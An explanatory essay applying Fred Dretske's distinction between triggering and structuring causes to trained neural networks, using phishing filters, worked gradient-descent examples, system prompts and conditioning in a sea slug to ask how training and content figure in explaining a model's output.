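# Triggering and structuring causes in explaining a trained network's behavior

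## Why a model gave an output, and the two kinds of answer

In the late 1980s, the American philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished between triggering and structuring causes of behavior. A triggering cause sets off a piece of behavior, and a structuring cause is whatever earlier made the system respond in that way. Dretske wanted to explain how the beliefs and desires of people and animals could account for what they do. The distinction also fits artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn their responses from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer.

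An email filter that uses such a network might flag a message as phishing, an attempt to get a password by fraud. The message asks the reader to confirm a bank password and includes a link whose address is a long jumble of letters and digits. Asked why the filter flagged it, one engineer says that the characters in the link produced internal values in the network that pushed the final score over the limit for flagging. Another says that the developers trained the network on thousands of fraudulent emails with links like that one. Both can be right, because the filter would probably have let the message through if either the link or those training emails had been absent.

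Real filters work much like this. *Dual-Path Phishing Detection* (2025) describes one in which a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes an email's text while a simpler model analyzes the characters in its links. Malicious links are a primary means of phishing attack, according to *AURA* (2026), a paper on another such filter, but a filter that checks only links will miss fraud contained entirely in the message's text. So the link mattered in this case, but the wording might matter in the next message.

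Biderman and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for language models in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, between the question "why did a model do X on Y input" and the question "why did the model develop this behavior?" They consider the second question more scientific, partly because an account of a training process applies to every model that the process produces. This ranking seems too hasty. A mail administrator deciding whether to release the message from quarantine needs to know what in it raised the score, and the network's history doesn't help much with that. Someone choosing which emails to add before the next round of training does need the history.

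### Weights and activations

A neural network works on numbers, so the program first converts the email into a list of them. The list then passes through layers of simple units. Each unit takes the values of the units in the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The temporary value it computes is called its activation. *Deep Name Collisions* (2017), a short guide to the field's overlapping jargon, sorts terms by whether they refer to values that change with each input, as activations do, or values fixed by earlier training, as weights are.

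Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* has an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit, with a weight of 0.1 from input to hidden and 0.3 from hidden to output. When the input is 5, the hidden unit computes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Its activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it passes on 0.5, and the output is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the input is 10 instead, the hidden activation becomes 1 and the output becomes 0.3, but the weights stay the same.

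Larger networks do the same thing many more times. The University of Oxford's *Neural Networks* (2025), a set of lecture slides, uses a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and ten outputs, which has about 13,000 parameters. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Parameters include weights and biases. A bias is a stored number that a unit adds to its sum, and here we can call it a weight too.

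The engineer explains the flag using only the input, the weights and the activations. The message supplies the input, the weights determine how the network processes it, and the activations are the intermediate results. Anyone with enough patience could work out the score from the input and the weights.

### How training changes the weights

A network typically starts with random weights, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, and its output at that point is useless. Training then corrects the weights by gradient descent. The training program gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. For every weight it computes a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

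The three-unit network can show one step of it. Suppose that the right output for the input 5 is 1, and call the two weights w₁ and w₂ and the output y, so that y = w₂ × w₁ × 5. Let the loss be ½(y − 1)². The output is 0.15, so y − 1 is −0.85, and the gradients are

- for w₁: (y − 1) × w₂ × 5 = −0.85 × 0.3 × 5 = −1.275
- for w₂: (y − 1) × w₁ × 5 = −0.85 × 0.1 × 5 = −0.425

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the program subtracts a tenth of each gradient from its weight, which raises w₁ from 0.1 to 0.2275 and w₂ from 0.3 to 0.3425. The output for the same input rises from 0.15 to about 0.39, and one more step on the same example brings it to about 0.68.

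After training on the example, the network keeps no copy of it, only two slightly different numbers, which the next example will shift again. Wollowski (2024) notes in *Large Language Models* that weights may fluctuate when a network trains on one item at a time, so a training program can instead run a batch of examples, average the errors and adjust the weights once. The effects of the examples are then mixed before any weight changes. The colleague who explains the flag by "the examples" is citing a real cause, but nobody can find the examples by inspecting the network.

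Developers choose the data, the loss and the step size, but gradient descent sets the final weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The people who built a filter may therefore have to ask why it flagged a message, which would be an odd question if they had written its rules themselves.

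### Language models, stages of training and checkpoints

A language model is a network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the most probable next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

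The random draw complicates the question of why a model gave an output. With the same weights and the same phrase, the model may continue with "all" on one run and "the" on another. If it wrote "the" on a particular run, that is partly because of the random number drawn. The phrase and the weights explain why "the" had a probability of 0.33. The email filter in the example is simpler because it flags whatever scores above a fixed limit.

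Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. In Trott's example, "I like my coffee with cream and" is followed by "sugar". A model that gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that word, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Post-training usually refers to everything developers do to the model after pretraining.

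Jurafsky and Martin say that a good model, given the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* followed by "A:", will assign a high probability to "Charles". They explain this by the model's training, which includes many lists of questions with factual answers. They take for granted that the question sets off the answer.

When a model is trained in more than one stage, "because of its training" is a rather vague answer. The transformer in *Dual-Path Phishing Detection* was fine-tuned, so it had learned from general text before it learned to sort emails. Its handling of ordinary English presumably comes largely from pretraining. It more likely learned to label certain kinds of message "phishing" during fine-tuning. Two filters fine-tuned on the same emails could still differ because they started from different pretrained networks.

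Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point during training. The model that the public uses is normally the last checkpoint. Outsiders rarely see the others, but *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an unusually open family of language models, announces the release of all the intermediate checkpoints and the training data, including a pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens.

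Checkpoints let researchers test the same model at different points in training. *How2Everything* (2026) did this for earlier OLMo models on a benchmark drawn from how-to procedures on the web. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.09 at step 9,000 of pretraining, 7.10 at step 187,000 and 10.43 at the end. A middle stage, which in this family uses more specialized data, raised the score to 22.29, and post-training raised it to 27.36. The 1-billion-parameter model ended pretraining at 1.59, rose to 6.39 in the middle stage, then fell to 5.96 after post-training. These scores show when an ability grew, but they don't by themselves identify which examples were responsible, because everything in a stage of training contributes to the next checkpoint.

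### What content could contribute

So far, both answers about the filter have referred only to links, numbers and training examples. Explanations of what people do appeal instead to what they believe and want. In an example from PhilPapers' *Externalism and mental causation*, someone puts a bucket over a fire because she believes that the water in it is frozen and she wants it liquid. The explanation seems to work because of the belief's content, which is what the belief represents. If she had believed that the water was steaming hot, she would not have put the bucket over the fire. In the paper's words, the belief has its effect "in virtue of the fact that it has that content".

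But physical causes seem to be enough. Her arms moved because muscles contracted, the muscles contracted because nerves fired, and so on back through her brain. The general principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) calls the completeness of the physical, is that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If that is true, a full causal account of how the bucket got to the fire need not mention that some state of her brain was *about* frozen water. *Content and causation* sets out the options that this seems to leave. Thoughts might have no physical effects, they might be physical states, or every action might have two separate causes, each sufficient. None of these looks very attractive. Dretske (2004) presented this as a difficulty for materialists, who hold that the mind is physical but still explain behavior by beliefs and desires.

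A cause can have properties that make no difference to a given effect. In an example that goes back to Dretske, a soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. The sound may have been a word with a meaning, but the glass broke because of the acoustics. The worry is that the same is true of beliefs. If a belief is a brain state, it can move an arm, but its content might have nothing to do with the movement.

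Content raises a further difficulty, because many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's past and present relations to the outside world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with another of Dretske's comparisons. A coin is a genuine quarter only if a United States mint produced it, but a vending machine responds only to the coin's own physical features, so a counterfeit with the same features works just as well. If brains likewise operate on the physical features of their own states, then the outside relations that give those states their content seem to have no more effect on behavior than the coin's origin has on the machine.

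The filter has the same problem as the vending machine. Suppose one unit has a high activation when a message contains a fraudulent link and a low one otherwise. An engineer might well say that this activation represents fraudulent links. (Whether activations represent anything is disputable, but the problem arises once someone explains the flag by saying they do.) The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, and an activation of 0.5 has the same effect whether the link leads to a thief or to an honest but badly named shop. *AURA* cites work by Sabir and colleagues which found that link classifiers are vulnerable to the equivalent of counterfeit coins, addresses that an attacker has crafted to alter features such as how random the characters look.

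The coin's origin seems to matter more when we explain how the filter and the machine came to be the way they are, rather than how they operate now. Engineers built the vending machine to accept objects of a certain size and weight because nearly all such objects are quarters. If slugs had been as common as quarters, the engineers would have built a different machine.

Someone who asks why the filter flagged the message may therefore be asking any of three questions. The first is what triggered the flag, and the answer is the message, through the activations its link produced. The second is why a link like that raises the network's score, and the answer is the network's training. The third and hardest is whether it matters to either answer that some state of the network is about fraudulent links, if any state is. The engineer explains the flag by the activations without saying that any of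 them are about fraudulent links. The colleague mentions fraud because the training emails were fraudulent, but gradient descent used only their text and labels.

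## Triggering causes and structuring causes

Dretske's answer to the third question depends on distinguishing the first two, and he liked to illustrate the difference with simple machines such as thermostats. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes the thermostat in his own house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The structuring cause, which is the movements of the person who installed the thermostat, explains that.

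*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a stranger case. Guests are at a friend's house on a warm day when the garage door opens. The heat bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the door's motor. However detailed an account of these steps they were given, the guests would still wonder why the thermostat controls the garage door at all. Perhaps their friend connected the two because he found that opening the door cools the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke.

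Dretske defined the two causes in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). *Beyond Mechanism* (Potter and Mitchell, 2025), a paper on causation in neuroscience, quotes the central passage, in which C is an event inside the system and M is what it produces. The triggering cause is whatever caused C, and it makes the process happen now. The structuring cause is "what caused C to cause M rather than something else".

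Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, added that a triggering cause comes before its effect and that the effect regularly follows it. He defined structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but nothing about the hand's movement determines that a cursor will move. With different software, the same movement could scroll the page or turn down the volume. So the structuring causes have to do with hardware and programming. Dretske (2010), in *Triggering and Structuring Causes*, still divided causal explanations the same way.

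### Behavior as a process

Dretske needed both C and M because he had an unusual view of what behavior is. When a rat presses a lever, he takes its behavior to be the whole process in which some state inside the rat causes its paw to move. Most people would say the behavior is the movement itself, which Dretske considers only the product of that process. His view lets him distinguish this case from one in which someone else moves the paw. In Lockery and Stich's example, when Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, the arm's movement isn't part of her behavior because its cause is outside her.

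Ludwig finds support for this in the way we describe actions. If I raise my arm, my arm rises, but my arm can rise without my raising it. "Why did my arm rise?" is a question about an event, while "Why did I raise my arm?" seems to be about a causal process, my moving the arm.

Why a heater came on is a different question from why closing its circuit turns it on. The heater came on because the room got cold, which made the thermostat close the circuit. Closing the circuit turns on the heater because someone connected the wires that way. The explanandum, or thing to be explained, is an event in the first case and a causal connection in the second. Dretske hoped that beliefs and desires could help answer the second kind of question, where they wouldn't compete with the physical causes of a movement. Ludwig, citing the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, replies that neurophysiology can answer both kinds.

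Dretske thought people fit the same pattern as thermostats. His 1988 book gives the example of a duke who stands up because the queen enters the room, in a passage that *Dretske and the causality of reasons* examines sentence by sentence. Her entry causes him to believe that she is entering, and this belief makes him stand. The structuring cause, presumably his upbringing, explains why the belief makes him stand rather than whistle.

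*Dretske and the causality of reasons* disputes the comparison, partly on the evidence of Dutch. Dutch speakers have one word for "because" that suits mere causes, as with the thermostat (*doordat*), and another that suits reasons, as with the duke (*aangezien*). Saying that the duke stood up *doordat* the queen entered suggests something like a mechanism in the threshold that stuck a needle into him when she stepped on it. This may well show that a reason is more than a trigger, but the queen's entry could still have been a trigger, since the duke would have stayed in his chair if she had stayed outside.

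### What a structuring cause is relative to

It might seem that some events are triggering causes by nature and others are structuring causes. Ludwig explains why this is wrong, and he credits Dretske with having made it clear in a 1993 paper, "Mental Events as Structuring Causes of Behavior". The installer's movements caused the thermostat to have a connection to the heater. They were the triggering cause of that connection, because they brought it about there and then. They are a structuring cause only of something later, the heater's coming on, which needed the connection. So a structuring cause is always relative to a type of effect and to a background condition that the effect requires. We can write this out as follows:

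*S is a structuring cause of M, given a trigger T and a condition K, if S caused K and T would not have produced M without K.*

The same analysis applies one step further back. Suppose the installer connected the wires because a customer phoned. The call triggered her work, and her apprenticeship as an electrician was a structuring cause of it. Without that training, a call about a thermostat would not have led her to connect anything.

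The relativity makes a practical difference for networks. Suppose a program raises a flag whenever the output of the network with one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit is above 0.5. Before training, an input of 5 gave an output of 0.15, so the program raised no flag. After two training steps, the same input gave about 0.68, so the program raised one. Those two steps are the structuring cause of that flag.

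Even the untrained network would have flagged an input of 20, because 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6. Training has since raised the output to about 2.7, but the structuring cause of the flag is still whatever gave the network its initial weights. If we ask instead why the output is above 2, the structuring cause is the training. "Because of its training" is therefore sometimes the wrong answer to a question about a trained network, even when the training changed every weight.

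### The scheme applied to a network

The email filter fits Dretske's scheme without much forcing.

| | Thermostat | Computer mouse | Email filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering cause | The room cools below 68 °F | A hand moves the mouse | A message comes in |
| Internal state C | The thermostat closes a circuit | The mouse sends a signal | The link produces certain activations |
| Output M | The heater comes on | The cursor moves | The score passes the limit for flagging |
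| Standing condition | The wires between thermostat and heater | The hardware and installed software | The weights |
| Structuring cause | Someone connected the wires | Engineers built and programmed the computer | Developers trained the network |

We have some choice about what to count as C. A large network has activations in every layer, and each layer's activations cause the next layer's. The three-unit network has only one hidden activation to choose, but even there the choice affects what the second question is about. The first weight determines how strongly an input activates the hidden unit, and the second determines how the hidden unit affects the output. Only the second weight lies between C and M. Two steps of training raised it from 0.3 to about 0.41, which changed what C does. Training also changed how the input produces C, because it raised the first weight from 0.1 to about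 0.33. The input 5 now produces a hidden activation of about 1.66 instead of 0.5.

Dretske's own cases are simpler because the indicator exists before it is connected to the behavior it controls. In Lockery and Stich's account, a rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on has internal states that correlate with the light from the beginning, and learning links one of them to the movement of its paw. Likewise, the thermostat's installer started with a metal strip that already bent with the temperature. Gradient descent adjusts what an activation correlates with and how it affects the output at the same time, so an activation that correlates with fraudulent links may not have existed before training. This is awkward for Dretske's account of learning, which starts from an existing indicator.

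Applying the distinction to language models requires a further adjustment, because Dretske required that an effect regularly follow its trigger, and a language model can continue the same phrase with different words. The simplest adjustment is to treat the probabilities of the possible next words as the effect, M. The word that appears then has an additional triggering cause, the random draw that selects it.

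### Why the weights are neither kind of cause

Dretske defined structuring causes as events, so a network's weights are not themselves a structuring cause. His wording can suggest otherwise, because just after giving the definition he applied the term to "hardware and programming conditions". Potter and Mitchell similarly suggest that when turning the key triggers a car's engine to start, the structuring cause could be the car's wiring. Ambiguity explains part of the confusion, since "wiring" and "programming" can each mean either what somebody did or the result, but "hardware" is harder to read as the name of an event.

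It still seems better to hold Dretske to his definition. The weights aren't the triggering cause of the flag, because nothing happened to them when the message arrived, and they were the same for all the messages the filter had just let through. Nor are they the structuring cause, because they are part of the arrangement that the structuring cause is supposed to explain. If someone asks why links like this raise the score and an engineer reads out the relevant weights, the engineer has described the connection between link and score precisely but hasn't explained how the network came to have it. In the definition above, the weights are K, and S is the training that produced them. But if an engineer changed one weight by hand, that edit would be the structuring cause of any flag that depended on it.

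The weights still make a difference. Potter and Mitchell distinguish producing causes from dependence causes. A ball that breaks a window is a producing cause, because it transfers energy to the glass. A dependence cause is anything that would have changed the outcome if it had been different, such as the strength of the glass. They count the settings of a neuron's synapses (its connections with other neurons) as dependence causes, because those settings affect whether the same incoming signals will make the neuron fire. Weights do much the same in an artificial network and can be called causes in this sense, but a different name for the events that produced them is still useful.

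The weights resemble what philosophers call a background condition. In an example from Skow's *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect* (2019), striking a match causes it to light, and the oxygen in the room is a background condition. The weights correspond to the oxygen, and a structuring cause corresponds to whatever put the oxygen there. Nobody asks where the oxygen came from, because rooms nearly always contain it. Weights differ between models, so we have more reason to ask where they came from.

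Which factor people call "the cause" also depends on their interests. For example, a machine might throw off a spark every minute in a sealed workshop with no oxygen. If air leaks in one day and the next spark starts a fire, people would say that the leak caused the fire. In Dretske's terms, the leak is the structuring cause and the spark is the triggering cause, even if investigators have little interest in the spark. His distinction depends on what each event did, once we have specified the effect and the condition.

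### System prompts, examples and models that keep learning

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually put a standing text, called a system prompt, before whatever the user types. Suppose the system prompt tells the model to answer in French, and a user who asks in English for a bread recipe gets one in French. The system prompt looks like a structuring cause because somebody wrote it weeks ago and it affects the answer to every message. But it also looks like part of the triggering cause, because it has not changed the weights and the model receives it as part of the input with each message.

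Both classifications can be right, because structuring causes are relative in the way Ludwig describes. If the trigger is the user's message alone, the presence of the system prompt is a background condition, and writing it was a structuring cause of the French answer. If the trigger is everything the model received, the weights are the background condition, and the structuring cause is the training that made the model follow such instructions. The second description is the better default because it separates facts about the model from one company's instructions, since the same weights would presumably have given the recipe in English without that system prompt.

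People's intentions can work rather like a system prompt. Slors (2019), in *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious*, argues that when people consciously initiate an action themselves, a consciously formed intention is typically its structuring cause. Someone might decide at breakfast to buy stamps, and at four o'clock the sight of a post office sends her in. The sight triggers the action, but the decision is why it has that effect. The comparison is imperfect, because she carries the intention around with her all day and the model has to get its system prompt again each time. (Some services save the activations computed from a system prompt and reuse them. They do this to save computing, and it isn't meant to change the answers.)

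Examples in a prompt are harder to classify because they closely resemble training. A user might paste in five emails labeled "phishing" or "genuine" and then a sixth with no label. A capable language model will often pick up the pattern, even an odd one, such as calling every email about a bank phishing. The five emails leave the weights unchanged, although they seem to do what thousands of emails did for the filter. They produce activations that the model uses when it processes the sixth email, and a new conversation begins without those activations.

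If we take the sixth email as the trigger, the five examples are a structuring cause of its label, and the condition they produced consists of activations rather than weights. The examples also triggered that condition, just as the installer's movements triggered the thermostat's connection to the heater. They could do so only because earlier training had produced a model that picks up patterns from its prompt. The claim that a model "learned it from examples" can therefore refer to examples in the training data or in the prompt. Deleting the examples from the prompt would remove the effect only in the second case.

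Some systems keep changing their weights while people use them. A filter might adjust its weights whenever a user reports a message as phishing. The same email can then be a triggering cause of one score and part of the structuring cause of another. On Monday it triggers its own score. The user reports it, the filter changes its weights, and on Tuesday the email is part of the structuring cause of another message's score. The input 5 also had both roles in the small network. The first time the network received it, it triggered an output of 0.15, and through the training step it contributed to the output of 0.39 the next time. It wasn't a structuring cause of the 0.15, because the weights changed only afterwards.

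In test-time training, a program adjusts a network's weights using the input it has just received, with a measure of error that doesn't require the right answer, and then computes the output. One input can therefore be both a triggering and a structuring cause of the same output. An engineer could still separate the two contributions by restoring the old weights, running the input again and comparing the results.

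Potter and Mitchell stress that the conditions under which an animal's neuron fires keep changing with its synapses and recent activity, so even a full record of its earlier settings would not be enough to predict its response. Dretske's distinction therefore applies more cleanly to a network whose weights stay fixed in use than to the rats and dukes he wrote about.

### Mayr's proximate and ultimate causes

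This distinction may remind biologists of the one Ernst Mayr drew in 1961 between proximate and ultimate causes. Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started its migration on the night of August 25. The proximate causes included the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to leave, and a mass of cold air that had passed over the area that day. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and that they had evolved a genetic constitution that makes them respond to such cues.

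The arrival of the cold air is a triggering cause and the evolution of warblers is a structuring cause, so the proximate/ultimate distinction overlaps with the triggering/structuring one. But some proximate causes are not triggers. The bird's readiness to migrate, for example, was already a standing condition when the cold air came. Ultimate causes are also a narrower category than structuring causes, because they belong to the history of the species. If a young bird learned its route by following older ones, that learning would be a structuring cause of where it flies but not an ultimate cause. Potter and Mitchell accept structuring causes on both evolutionary and individual timescales. *Naturalising Agent Causation* likewise traces an organism's causal power to its own past experiences and those of its ancestors.

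The four questions Niko Tinbergen asked about animal behavior in 1963, which Potter and Mitchell list, fit networks better. He asked what a behavior is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it and how it developed during the animal's lifetime. Describing a network's training answers the question about development. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights of a single network, whereas evolution selects among a population. People sometimes compare training to evolution anyway, because both are long processes that nobody steers in detail.

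## How learning could make content explain behavior

The soprano would have shattered the glass whatever word she sang, as long as the pitch and volume were the same. Dretske needed a case in which changing what a state means would have changed what it does, and he thought learning provides one. What a state in an animal's brain indicates may have no effect on today's movement, but it can affect whether the animal ever learns to make that movement.

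### From indication to content

His account starts with indicators, which are much simpler than beliefs. An indicator is a state that reliably accompanies some condition in the world. Lockery and Stich give the example of a tree with an unusually wide fifth ring, which indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. The ring indicates this whether or not anyone looks at it. If the tree stood in a dry place, the ring may also indicate that a lot of rain fell that year. Most indicators indicate many things at once.

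An indicator can't be wrong. Ludwig reports that Dretske, replying to critics, clarified that one thing indicates another only if it makes the other certain, given fixed background conditions. If a wide tree ring could equally have come from a neighbor's garden hose, it doesn't indicate rain. Beliefs are often wrong, so a belief must be more than an indicator.

Dretske adds the idea of a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and a state with the function of indicating something can also fail. The engineer who designed a thermostat put the metal strip in the circuit because it bends with the room's temperature, which gives the strip the function of indicating that temperature. If someone holds a lighter under the strip in a warm room, it misrepresents the room's temperature. But the strip's function comes from the engineer's beliefs and purposes, the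 sort of thing Dretske was trying to explain. He therefore needed a function that nobody had assigned, and he found one in a rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on. His account has four steps.

1. *Indication.* Before any training, some state C in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. C has no effect on the lever.
2. *Recruitment.* Pressing the lever brings food only while the light is on. After enough rewarded presses, C starts to cause the pressing movement, M. It gains this control because it indicates the light.
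3. *Function.* C thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on, and this is its content. If something else now produces C in the dark, C misrepresents the light as being on, and the rat presses for nothing.
4. *Explanation.* The content of C therefore figures in the answer to why C causes M.

The fourth step is the disputed one. Ludwig objects that by the time C acquires its function, it already causes M. The second step is easier to defend. If the experimenter had supplied food when a bell rang, regardless of the light, C would have had the same physical properties, but an indicator of the bell would have come to control the paw instead. So what C indicated made a difference, unlike what the soprano's word meant.

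Dretske was willing to call C a belief, or at least a proto-belief. Lockery and Stich trace this to an idea he took from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, that a belief is a kind of map by which we steer. In Dretske's version, a state becomes part of the map when learning lets the animal use the state's information.

The rat also had to want the food, or it would not have learned to press when the light was on. As Ludwig explains, Dretske identifies a pure desire for an outcome R with a tendency to form a link between an indicator and M when M leads to R while that indicator is active. On this view, a rat wants food if getting food builds such links in it. The fact that the desire is for food, rather than for water or warmth, is supposed to help explain why C causes M.

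During training, the loss plays part of the same role, because it determines which changes count as improvements. But the loss is part of the training program, not the network. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network has no tendency to build links. By Dretske's definition, a trained filter doesn't want anything, even if some of its states have content.

### A filter with two features

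A phishing filter with one logistic unit shows how a fact about indication can affect a weight. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability p that the message is phishing. A sum of zero gives p = 0.5, and larger sums bring p closer to 1. All the weights start at zero, so the untrained filter gives every message p = 0.5.

Each message has two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). Feature *a* is a link with a long, jumbled address. Feature *b* is that the message arrived before noon. The label y is 1 for phishing and 0 for genuine, and half the messages are phishing. Feature *a* matches the label 90% of the time and *b* matches it 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

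Suppose that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the right label. Gradient descent then changes the weight of a feature x by

*learning rate × E[(y − p)x]*

where E means the average over all the messages, and the learning rate is the step size. A message without the feature contributes nothing, because x is 0. A phishing message with the feature contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a genuine one contributes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. For 100 messages and a learning rate of 1, the first update works out as follows.

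| | In 50 phishing messages | In 50 genuine messages | Total contribution | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature *a* | 45 | 5 | 22.5 − 2.5 = 20 | 0.2 |
| Feature *b* | 25 | 25 | 12.5 − 12.5 = 0 | 0 |

After this one step, a message with a jumbled link gets a probability of about 0.55, no matter when it arrived. If arrival times are unrelated to links and training continues until the weights settle, the weight for *a* ends up at about 4.4, the bias at about −2.2 and the weight for *b* at zero. Messages with jumbled links then get 0.9 and the others get 0.1.

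The two weights started equal and the program applied the same rule to both, so the different results must come from how well each feature matched the labels. If a feature matches the label in a proportion m of the messages (equally often for phishing and genuine ones), its first update is (2m − 1)/4. That is 0.2 when m is 0.9, zero when m is 0.5, and −0.2 when m is 0.1. Each message pushes the weight up or down by the same amount, and *a*'s weight gets more pushes up than down because *a* indicates phishing. That fact is therefore part of the explanation, even though it isn't a property of any one message and the program never checks whether it is true.

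If *b* had correlated with phishing during training and *a* had not, *b* would have gained the weight instead of *a*. But the trained filter would still give 0.9 to a message with a jumbled link even if every phisher switched to tidy addresses tomorrow. What *a* indicates mattered during training, but it now matters as little to the filter's operation as the meaning of the soprano's word did in that example.

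This example is less favorable to Dretske than it may look, partly because 45 of the 50 messages with jumbled links are phishing. The feature therefore makes phishing 90% probable, whereas his strict definition of indication requires certainty. Gradient descent has no such requirement. Lockery and Stich describe indication more loosely, as a strong correlation, and some looser definition seems necessary to cover nearly everything a network learns.

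The other is that the update depends on the labels, whose accuracy depends on the people who wrote them. Suppose that *a* matches actual fraud 90% of the time, but the labelers mislabel one message in ten at random. Then *a* matches the label in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, and the first update falls to 0.16. If they had labeled the messages by tossing a coin, the update would be zero, however well the feature indicated fraud. Fraud therefore helped to produce the 0.2 only through people who could recognize it.

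The filter in the example also starts with a ready-made indicator, whereas a larger network has to develop its indicators during training. But even before training, one of the larger network's hidden units might match the label 52% of the time by luck. By the same formula, the weight from that unit to the output would rise by about 0.01, because the unit is already a weak indicator. The same training step can also make the unit a better indicator, but the change in its outgoing weight at each step still depends on what the unit indicates at that point.

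### Conditioning in a sea slug

Dretske's account of the rat assumes that brains contain separate indicators and that learning connects them selectively to movements. Lockery and Stich compared these assumptions with what neurobiologists knew in 1989. The rat learns by operant conditioning, in which a reward depends on what the animal does, and neurobiologists knew little about it. They knew much more about classical conditioning, in which the reinforcement follows a stimulus whatever the animal does, as when Pavlov's dogs got meat powder after the bell. Lockery and Stich argue that the difference doesn't matter for this purpose, because in both cases the indicator that gains control is the one whose stimulus goes with reinforcement.

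The best evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Each sensory neuron in the siphon responds to touch on a particular part of it and connects directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. A shock to the tail makes the slug pull in its gill much harder. Experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with tail shocks. Afterwards, that neuron produced a stronger gill response, but a siphon neuron they had not paired with shocks did not. Later work located the change at the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

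This is quite close to Dretske's picture, with touch on one spot as F, the sensory neuron's activity as C and the gill's movement as M. It is also close to the filter, with the paired neuron as feature *a*, the unpaired one as *b* and the synapse as a weight.

The thermostat's installer created a new connection, whereas conditioning only strengthened one of the slug's existing neural connections. Lockery and Stich don't think this difference undermines Dretske's account, because it doesn't matter whether learning creates a connection or strengthens an old one, as long as the explanation of why it favored one neuron's connection over another's refers to what each neuron indicated. The same reasoning covers gradient descent, which only changes the weights of an ordinary network's existing connections.

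### Which of the things it indicates does a state represent?

Lockery and Stich were less impressed by the account of content. An indicator C indicates many things, so Dretske has to say which of them it represents. His rule is that C represents whichever one explains why C came to cause M.

Dretske's rule can be tested on one of his own examples. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat. Viceroys look like monarchs but don't store it. A bird eats several foul monarchs and learns to avoid them. It may also have eaten a viceroy and a harmless monarch, which tasted fine. The bird's internal state C now occurs when it sees a foul monarch, a harmless monarch or a viceroy. By Dretske's rule, C seems to represent only foul monarchs, because only they punished the bird.

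The rule gives an odd result when applied to operant conditioning. Suppose that food follows only some of the rat's presses while the light is on. The rule then implies that C represents only the flashes on which food arrived. But the rat can't tell these flashes from the others, and it keeps pressing when no food comes. It would be much more natural to say that it has learned about the light. If C instead represents whatever triggers it, then the bird's state represents viceroys too. In that case C is never wrong, and Dretske can no longer account for misrepresentation, which he introduced functions to explain.

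The filter suggests a partial defense. The five genuine messages with jumbled links also contributed to the first update, which would have been 0.225 rather than 0.2 if those five had lacked the feature. In the same way, the unrewarded flashes presumably affected how strongly the rat's C came to control its paw, so the rewarded flashes alone don't quite explain the connection. The explanation is how well the light predicted food over the whole course of training. This makes it reasonable to say that C represents the light, but it doesn't settle the case of the bird, because the look shared by monarchs and viceroys also predicted a foul taste.

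Another repair would be to drop functions. We could explain the rat's behavior by citing the conditions that accompanied a circuit's activity during learning and the movement that activity produces now. This may be enough to explain the pressing. But the circuit could then never misrepresent anything, and without the possibility of misrepresentation there seems little reason to speak of content.

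The choice matters for the filter too. An activation that responds to jumbled links might represent jumbled links, phishing, or messages that a labeler would call phishing. If an honest shop sends a message with a jumbled link, the activation is correct on the first reading and mistaken on the second. Dretske's strict definition favors the first reading, because the activation guarantees only that a jumbled link is present. The size of the update favors the other two, since even a feature that detected jumbled links perfectly would have gained no weight if they had been equally common in genuine mail. If the labelers make no mistakes, "phishing" and "what a labeler would call phishing" fit exactly the same messages, so the training numbers give no basis for choosing between them.

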